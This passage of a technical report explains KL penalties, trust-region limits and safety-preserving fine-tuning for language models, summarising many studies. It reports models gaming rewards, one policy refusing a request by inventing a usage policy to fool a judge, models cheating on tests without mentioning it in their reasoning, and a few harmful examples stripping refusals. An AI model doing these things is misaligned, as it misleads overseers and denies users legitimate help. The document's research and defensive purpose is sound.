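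Becker and colleagues report success rates with TROLL that are 3 to 10 percentage points higher than with clipping in maths and 7 to 18 points higher in code. The gains in maths held with several ways of estimating advantages, and some models trained stably with TROLL where clipping failed entirely. But the strict limit applies to the replacement distribution, and the network's own output, which users will receive, can still exceed it, because an extra term in the objective pulls the network towards the replacement without guaranteeing that the two match.

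Clipping remains in wide use despite these criticisms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) covers algorithms including PPO, GRPO and two newer relatives, GSPO and CISPO. GSPO computes the ratio for a whole answer instead of each token. CISPO still applies the gradient to tokens whose probabilities have changed a lot, and Qi and colleagues criticise it for ignoring the trust region.

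All of these methods measure change from a policy that is replaced after every batch, so, like other per-step limits, they don't limit the total change. If a token starts at a probability of 0.01 and the reward favours it every time, its probability can pass 0.5 after 22 batches even if no batch raises it by more than 20%. With DAPO's upper limit of 28%, this can happen after 16 batches.

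## A penalty for drifting from the starting model, and reward hacking

PPO's clipping doesn't limit the total change in the policy, so developers who train language models often add a penalty on the policy's distance from a reference model, measured by KL divergence. The reference is usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began.

The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it should measure falls. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so training relies on a substitute called a proxy reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Other proxies are rules that check a final answer and language models that act as judges.

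*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives like a human. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the cars behind them stuck.

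### What the penalty does to an answer's probability

With the penalty, training maximises:

average r(y) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here r(y) is the proxy reward for an answer y, π is the current policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the program estimates the penalty token by token, while the reward usually arrives at the end of the answer. A token whose probability has risen from 1% to 10% adds β × ln 10, or about 2.3β, to the penalty.

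The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on the policy, and it reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer with probability 1% and all others with a combined probability of 99%. The rare answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

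| β | Multiplier for the rare answer | Its final probability | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

The result is the same whether the rare answer is an elegant proof or a trick that fools the reward model, because the only reward in the formula is the proxy. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, gives the example of two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model. If the proxy ranks the worse one higher, the optimal policy produces it more often, and a smaller β widens the gap.

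The penalty protects most against answers that the reference model almost never gives. In the example, the rare answer reaches 50% when β is about 0.22. If its starting probability were one in a million, β would have to fall to about 0.07. The penalty therefore makes bizarre exploits harder to learn than familiar ones, but it does the same to useful ideas that the reference model almost never produces.

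The penalty is meant to keep the model's answers within the range where the reward model is accurate. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, which usually come from the starting model or similar models, so its predictions are most reliable for such answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that staying close to the starting model also preserves reasonable language. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that training with the penalty still maximises a flawed reward, only over a smaller set of policies, and argues for correcting the reward itself.

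### How quality rises and then falls

To measure reward hacking, researchers need to know the true reward, but human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold-standard" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold-standard scores.

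The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a curve in the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 and falls back to its starting value of zero at a divergence of 55. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the decline was weaker. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

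Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its curve is d × (a − bd), with different coefficients. They chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6, and then tested it up to 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too high for another.

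In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to zero. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on the divergence reached. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower divergence on the same curve, so it helped the gold score no more than stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

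Their formula suggests that fresh human judgements could do more. If developers divide training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score rises by b × d × ln k. In the illustrative example, four rounds would raise it from 1.36 to 3.2 at the same distance. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up to d. The group tested neither assumption.

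*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. Both studies used a model in place of human judges, so neither shows what happens when people prefer a convincing answer to a correct one.

### Experiments with stronger and weaker penalties

Whether the penalty's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on how easily a model can exploit the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems. In one condition, a rule checked the answers. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 after being shown the correct one. The table shows the share of test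 problems each model solved.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its maths ability without the penalty and improved with it. The smaller model got higher scores from the judge by writing many brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularisation penalises the size of the gradient instead of the distance from the reference, which steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when the weights change a little. Ackermann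 and colleagues argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the reward, so avoiding such peaks still lets the model move far in other directions. They acknowledge that this would fail if a proxy had a broad, flat region of wrong answers.

A penalty can also preserve bad behaviour that training would have reduced. In one condition of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made exploits about 10 percentage points less common among answers that passed the automatic check. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 cancelled this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty had kept the model close to the reference model's mixture of honest and dishonest solutions.

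The penalty does not always help when a language model acts as the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models against smaller judges, with the larger gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. With judges that scored answers directly, they saw the pattern that Gao and colleagues described. By default they trained without a KL penalty because they had not seen it improve performance.

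Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got high scores from the gold judge, but they had learned to deceive that judge too. One of them, based on Llama-3.1-8B, refused the user's request, made up a usage policy that prohibited it, and declared the refusal appropriate. It beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on programming problems with tests that were easy to cheat. The prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them. They compared penalty strengths (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and each model learned to cheat under most of these settings. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning more often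 when β was 0.02 than when it was 0.

This suggests that a penalty can make cheating harder to spot, although the group detected mentions with a keyword search, which also counts cases where the model considers a cheat and rejects it. The penalty may have this effect because a cheat takes only a few tokens of code, while discussing it would change many tokens of reasoning and so increase the KL penalty more.

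The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why weak penalties fail. With β = 0.02 and a reward difference of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of choosing the exploit over an honest answer by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Even at 0.04, which *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives as a common value for training with automatic checks, the factor is about 70 billion. Many programs rescale rewards, so the effective numbers vary, and a real run usually stops long before the optimum. But at these strengths, the penalty affects how quickly a model reaches an exploit much more than whether it would eventually reach one.

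A well-tuned penalty can still prevent failures that a per-step limit does not. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the KL penalty with an objective that rewards varied answers but has no reference model. Without the reference, a 2.8-billion-parameter model kept drifting and eventually exploited the reward, even with a PPO clipping range of 0.0001, which is 2,000 times tighter than usual. Training with the KL penalty remained stable at a higher learning rate.

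*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises the penalty for discouraging departures from the reference model equally in all directions. It proposes suppressing only updates for which the reward model is unreliable. On a summarisation task, this method reached a higher gold score than any KL penalty in the comparison.

### Rare answers with enormous rewards

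A model can earn an enormous proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting model stays close to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether this can happen depends on the tail of the reward's distribution, which is how quickly extreme values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the chance of an extreme value falls at least exponentially as the value grows. In a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

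Suppose that under the reference model, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², which is a heavy tail. A policy could copy the reference almost all the time but give answers with rewards above t with probability 10/t. These answers alone add at least 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence is roughly:

(10/t) × ln(10t)

For t = 1,000 the divergence is 0.09, and for t = 1,000,000 it is 0.00016. In the second case the policy behaves like the reference model in 99,999 of 100,000 answers. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the answers are no better on average than before, and the divergence is too small to show that a few of them are exploits. With a light tail, in which the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), the same shift would produce a divergence of about 10 even for very large t.

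Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed. They also prove that weakening the penalty can raise an answer's true quality without limit if that quality is light-tailed but unbounded, and the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of it. Independence probably fails in practice, since Gao and colleagues' gold scores peaked and then fell.

To find out which case applies, the group used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, and one was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that would make the strategy worthwhile. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of 13.35, because the chatbot was so unlikely to write that sequence, and would have raised the average reward by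 only about 0.02.

So heavy tails probably don't explain the hacking in the experiments with language models. Any reward with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, also rules out this failure. It would become relevant if developers trained on rewards with no maximum, such as the money an AI system earns. Even then, the proofs show only that such policies exist, and training might find a different one.

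### Other ways to measure distance

Laidlaw and colleagues propose keeping the distance limit but changing what it measures. The usual penalty compares the trained policy's choices with the base policy's in each situation, but small differences can add up to a very different outcome. In their simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, its choices stay close to the base policy's, yet the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there.

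They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the sum of p²/q over all outcomes, minus 1. It grows much faster when a policy does something the base policy rarely did. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 60% gives a KL divergence of 2.1 and a χ² divergence of 35. In the heavy-tailed example above, the χ² divergence stays near 100 however large t becomes, so it would reveal the shift. But with a heavier tail of 1/t^1.5, it would also shrink towards zero.

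These two changes lead to a guarantee. If the proxy has a correlation of ρ with the true reward under the base policy, then:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of its own reward. At a χ² divergence of 1, the proxy gain must exceed 0.44 to guarantee any true gain if the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9, and 0.87 if the correlation is 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues show that penalties on choices alone generally can't provide such a guarantee.

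They tested the idea in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
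| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse. The new penalty also allowed improvement in the glucose task, where the KL penalty on choices kept the policy at about its starting level. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing occupancy is equivalent to comparing choices, so only the switch to χ² could matter. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The occupancy measure should matter more for language models that act over many steps, such as agents that use tools.

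The group used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which makes all the methods look better than they would in practice, since a developer who could measure the true reward would train on it. According to the guarantee, the right strength depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which a developer would have to estimate. The occupancy divergence is also harder to compute, and the group had to train an extra network to approximate it.

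### Moving the reference model

A fixed reference model can stop useful learning. According to the current edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training with automatic checks typically stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL penalty outweighs the reward. The GLM-4.5, Olmo and DAPO teams dropped the penalty. ProRL, a 2025 method, kept it but periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, clearing the optimizer's running averages each time.

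Each reset brings the penalty back to zero and lets the model move away again. If training reaches the optimum in every round, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Ackermann and colleagues point out that i rounds then produce the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/i. In the earlier example with β = 1, the rare answer rises from 1% to 2.7% after one round, 6.9% after two, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten.

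With resets, the penalty therefore limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. This removes the obstacle to learning both new skills and exploits. A slower pace helps only if someone tests the model between rounds and stops the training when the answers get worse.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, with a gold reward model as the judge. Compared with a fixed reference model, resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 54.1% to 70.2% for one with half a billion. For a third model, with 1.5 billion, the share was about the same (82.5% against 82.0%). On a broader set of instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty at one model size and worse at two, with the largest loss at 3 billion parameters (49.2% against 52.8%).

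A weaker fixed penalty did not match the results on the summaries, although in theory it leads to the same optimum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the late part of each round. Once the reward has levelled off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles in a flatter region, where they found the reward model to be more accurate. The next round starts from there. If they are right, the benefit comes from training long enough between resets, and frequent resets would let the model move further from the starting model without making the reward more reliable.

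## Fine-tuning a language model without losing its safety training

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished language model on a smaller dataset, for example to make it write database queries or answer letters in a company's style. This training is usually supervised, meaning that the model receives requests with example answers, and each update raises the probability of the words in those answers. By default there is no KL penalty, so the training does not penalize the model for diverging from its original outputs.

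Fine-tuning can cause a model to lose its safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could remove most of a model's refusals, and that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken them. A provider can try to filter out harmful examples, but filtering does not prevent the weakening caused by harmless data.

Researchers measure how much safety training a model has lost by sending it harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Another language model judges the answers, and the share it labels harmful is called the attack success rate, even when no one intends an attack. A common test set is HEx-PHI, which has 330 harmful requests in 11 categories.

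### Harmless data and the learning rate

Fine-tuning on harmless data damages a model's safety training much more in some experiments than in others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on dialogue summaries, database queries and school maths problems. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained five newer models on the same kind of maths problems. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news stories by topic.

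| Study | Model | Harmless task | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Maths | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Qi and colleagues | Gemma-1.1-7B | Summaries | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Goel and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini | Maths | 1.4% | 29.0% |
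| Goel and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | News topics | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The last row uses HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests. Goel and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.0001 for 20 passes through the data, and Wang and colleagues with 0.00003 for three passes. The gentler training did less damage to safety, as expected, but the models and tasks also differed.

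Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, varied the learning rate while training on harmless examples chosen because they do unusual damage to safety. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005, so the group suggests a lower rate as a simple defence. The test did not measure how well the model learned, so it does not show how much a lower rate would reduce learning.

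Training on ordinary harmless data did far less damage to safety than training on openly harmful examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.18 to 1.38 after training on one general instruction dataset and to 1.61 after another, compared with 3.55 after training on the harmful examples. The harmless training also lowered the model's score on a test of general ability from 5.4 to 3.9 and 3.4.

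Small updates preserve bad behaviour as well as good. Guan and colleagues used clinical questions to fine-tune a model that had already become harmful, and its harmfulness fell more sharply at higher learning rates. A low learning rate is therefore a sensible precaution only if the model is safe to begin with.

### How six updates can undo the refusals

A low learning rate gives little protection against harmful data. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples at a rate of 0.00002, below Guan and colleagues' plateau. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. If the optimizer is Adam, six updates at this rate can move a weight by at most about 0.00012.

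Such small changes are enough because the refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which has had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than when to say these words.

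When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model went on to give harmful content in 42% of cases. This rose to 57% when they supplied 40 tokens. The KL divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model was much higher at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than at later ones.

This makes safety easy to remove. Suppose, for example, that a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 but, once started, finishes it with probability 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.0009. If fine-tuning raises only the probability of starting, to 0.5, the probability of the whole answer becomes 0.45. The training signal is also strongest at the start. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 6.9 for a probability of 0.001 and 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. In the experiment, the loss and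 the gradients were largest at the first tokens.

One remedy is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued it in 2.8% of cases, compared with 42% for the original. It won 49.5% of comparisons on a general test, down slightly from 51.8%. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its safety less than the original's, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the safety training.

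### Protecting the first words

Qi and colleagues also designed an update limit for fine-tuning that is strict at the start of an answer and loose afterwards. For each token in the training data, let r be the fine-tuned model's probability for that token divided by the original model's. The method multiplies the token's gradient by:

2/(1 + r^β)

At the beginning r is 1, so the factor is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, the factor shrinks. The constant β sets how quickly this happens:

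| β | Factor at r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The group used a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Unlike PPO's clipping, the factor that scales each token's gradient shrinks gradually and never reaches zero. It only slows change, so the probability of even a strongly protected token can keep shifting if training goes on long enough.

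The method worked well on both models the group tested. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 4.6% with the method and 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma's rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. The protection was weaker when the data trained the model to obey every request (8.1% on Llama and 9.1% on Gemma). It was also weaker on Llama when the data taught the model to misbehave only after a secret phrase (10.9%).

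With the limit, models fine-tuned on harmless data still learned most of what they would have learned without it. Each cell gives the task score and then the attack success rate, in percent.

| Model and task | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | First words protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, summaries | 25.5 / 1.5 | 51.7 / 23.4 | 50.1 / 3.2 |
| Llama-2, database queries | 14.9 / 1.5 | 99.1 / 15.4 | 98.5 / 3.2 |
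| Llama-2, maths | 25.5 / 1.5 | 41.7 / 3.3 | 37.4 / 2.0 |
| Gemma, summaries | 36.0 / 1.8 | 51.5 / 2.0 | 51.9 / 2.4 |
| Gemma, database queries | 88.0 / 1.8 | 99.2 / 2.8 | 98.6 / 2.4 |
| Gemma, maths | 28.5 / 1.8 | 63.3 / 2.9 | 63.6 / 1.7 |

The limit reduced task performance most in maths on Llama-2, where it removed about a quarter of the improvement from fine-tuning while preventing a rise in attack success of less than two percentage points. On Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning had done almost no damage to safety, so the limit had little to prevent, but it also reduced task performance by almost nothing.

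Later tests by other groups were less favourable. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with 10% harmful examples mixed in, ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 56.6% to 81.7%, but protecting the first words left it at 56.0%. The protected model still answered 80% of the HarmBench requests harmfully, so the limit blocked the learning without preserving most of the safety. Goel and colleagues found that the method's protection also deteriorated sharply at higher learning rates.

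### A penalty that follows the predicted risk

A fixed KL penalty treats all training examples alike. If it is strong enough to stop a model from learning harmful answers, it also slows the learning of harmless ones. Goel and colleagues let the penalty vary with a risk score s between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − β) × task loss + β × KL penalty

β = 0.1 + 0.8s

The task loss has nine times the weight of the penalty when a batch looks harmless (s = 0), and the weights are reversed when it looks fully harmful. The score can come from a language model that rates the harmfulness of the outputs. It can also come from a predictor that needs much less computation, a linear formula applied to the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer. Given one harmful and one harmless request, this predictor ranks the harmful one higher more than 90% of the time.

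In the main test, the group trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to about 97% for every model. With the adaptive penalty, the rate stayed between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to the models' starting levels. Protecting only the first words resulted in rates of 4.3% to 14.0%.

This test does not show that adapting the penalty helps. Every example was harmful, so the ideal score is always 1 and the method becomes a fixed penalty with a weight of 0.9. The group tried that fixed penalty on two of the models and got 9.3% and 6.7%, nearly the same as the adaptive version's 9.1% and 6.7%.

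An adaptive penalty should be most useful when harmful examples are rare. Goel and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a general instruction dataset at rates of 1% to 9%. The attack success rate was between 63% and 95% after ordinary fine-tuning, but 9% or less with the adaptive penalty. Models trained with the penalty won an average of 69% of comparisons on ordinary requests, compared with 71% for models trained without it, so the penalty reduced learning only slightly. The experiment did not include a strong fixed penalty, so it does not show how much of that learning depended on the adaptation.

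The risk score also measures only whether the data look harmful. Harmless data can weaken refusals too, and the penalty is weakest on such data. After training on maths problems alone, Phi-3.5-mini had an attack success rate of 19% with the adaptive penalty, compared with 29% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.4% before training. The method also helped little with Qwen2.5-7B when the examples taught obedience without containing much harmful content. The rate rose from 3.4% to 16.0%, compared with 22.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

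Goel and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from objectives that do not adapt, and is not fundamental. The results on mixed data support them in part. The results on harmless data show that an adaptive limit works only as well as it predicts what will do damage, and the content of an example predicts this imperfectly.

### Protecting fifty words

Wang and colleagues apply the penalty to only 50 tokens, the ones whose probability safety training raised most when the model answered harmful requests. They found these tokens by comparing the probabilities given by a safety-trained model and its base model. The tokens include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

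To test whether these tokens matter, the group changed their probabilities in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which gave harmful answers to 33.5% of harmful requests. Making the 50 tokens more likely reduced this rate to 0.5%, while making 50 random tokens more likely had almost no effect. Banning the chosen tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. So making these tokens more likely is enough to make a model refuse, but it can sometimes refuse without them.

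The fine-tuning method PACT adds a KL penalty that compares the new model with the original only on those 50 tokens, leaving the rest of the vocabulary free to change. The penalty is strongest on the tokens whose probability safety training had raised the most.

Harmful training data cause a problem for any penalty of this kind. To compare the two models at the tenth word of an example answer, the program gives both the first nine. If those nine words already comply with a harmful request, the original model is likely to continue complying, because its safety training is shallow. It then gives refusal words a low probability, and the penalty trains the new model to do the same. PACT therefore also has the original model predict the next word without the user's request, and mixes the two predictions. The mixing matters most early in the answer, so PACT reduces it later.

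The group added these parts one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B on news topics with 10% harmful examples:

| Version | Task accuracy | Attack success on StrongREJECT | On HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| Penalty on 50 tokens only | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| + heavier weights for the most important tokens | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| + prediction without the request | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
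| + fading later in the answer | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Correcting the original model's predictions improved HarmBench results far more than any other change, including the choice of the 50 tokens. No version in this experiment combined the correction with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, so the 50-token list may matter less than the method's name suggests. The penalty on the whole vocabulary did much worse here than in Goel and colleagues' tests, where its weight was nine times that of the task. Task accuracy barely changed between versions, which suggests that sorting news is too easy to show how much the limits hinder learning.

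Results varied more for maths problems with the same share of harmful examples. Each cell shows accuracy, then attack success on HarmBench, both in percent.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | First words protected | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 / 7.0 | 81.7 / 94.5 | 56.0 / 80.0 | 80.9 / 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.4 / 9.5 | 75.6 / 87.0 | 77.6 / 78.5 | 75.8 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.8 / 16.0 | 46.4 / 77.0 | 43.7 / 34.5 | 44.2 / 4.0 |
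| Gemma-2-9B | 73.5 / 0.0 | 75.7 / 86.0 | 78.6 / 42.5 | 79.8 / 14.5 |

PACT had the best balance on most of these models. On Qwen2.5-7B, though, the attack success rate after training with PACT was still four times as high as before training. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 83.2% to 90.9% with hardly any loss of safety, while PACT reached only 88.6%.

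The accuracy figures are a weak measure of plasticity. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 56.6% of the maths problems in Wang and colleagues' test and 89.2% of problems from the same dataset in Goel and colleagues' test. The difference must come from how the two groups asked for and scored the answers, so much of the improvement from 56.6% to 81.7% may be the model learning the expected answer format. In Goel and colleagues' test, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of four of the five models, and the limits helped by preserving skill the models already had. Neither experiment shows whether a limited model can learn maths it did not already know.

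### How distance bounds the loss of safety

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse a simple distance limit in theory. Let θ_s be the parameters of the safety-trained model, and let fine-tuning choose any parameters θ within a distance ε of them. They measure safety by the loss on the answers that a safe model should give, so a higher loss means that those answers have become less likely. Then:

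safety loss at θ ≤ safety loss at θ_s + L × ε

Here L is the sensitivity, the fastest rate at which the safety loss can change with distance inside the permitted region. If L is 2 and ε is 0.1, the loss can rise by at most 0.2. A rise of that size makes a safe answer about 18% less likely on average. This bound has the same form as the guarantee behind STABLE's drift budget.

The limit on learning follows from the slope of the task loss. Let g be the gradient of that loss at θ_s, and let M be a bound on how quickly the gradient changes nearby. Chen and colleagues show that the best permitted model can reduce the task loss by at least:

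‖g‖²/(2M)

This requires a step of length ‖g‖/M, so ε must be at least that large. If it is smaller, the same assumptions guarantee a reduction of only ‖g‖ε − Mε²/2, which shrinks to zero as ε does. With ‖g‖ = 4, M = 20 and L = 2, the two sides of the trade-off look like this:

| Distance limit ε | Largest rise in safety loss | Guaranteed fall in task loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
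| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.175 |

In this example, halving ε once reduces the guaranteed learning by a quarter, and halving it again removes more than 40% of what is left. Both columns are bounds, so the real loss of safety may be much smaller and the real improvement on the task may be larger.

To use the first bound, an engineer would need to know L, which can be very large. The six updates that undid Llama-2's refusals moved each weight by a tiny amount. Sensitivity also differs between models, which may be why limits on the weights transfer poorly. Wang and colleagues tested AsFT, a method that discourages weight changes in directions associated with unsafe behaviour. After they used it to train models on maths with 10% harmful examples, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 7% for Llama-3.2-1B and 95% for Llama-3.1-8B.

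Chen and colleagues compared the distance limit with a second strategy, which mixes safety examples into the training data and puts no limit on the weights. In theory, the safety examples conflict with the other training examples only where the same request appears in both sets with different answers, so a model can learn to write code from one set and to refuse to help with crimes from the other without sacrificing either. The safety examples protect better the more they resemble the original safety data.

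In experiments with Llama-2-7B, the distance limit preserved the original behaviour well but restricted learning more than mixing in data did. The "safety" data in these experiments were general instructions with answers by GPT-4, so the results show how well the model retained its earlier training in general, not refusals in particular. Guan and colleagues tested actual safety examples and found that as few as five reduced the harm from their selected data. Adding more examples with explicit refusals reduced the harm further, but adding more with neutral answers sometimes increased it slightly.

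### When an acceptable average hides failures

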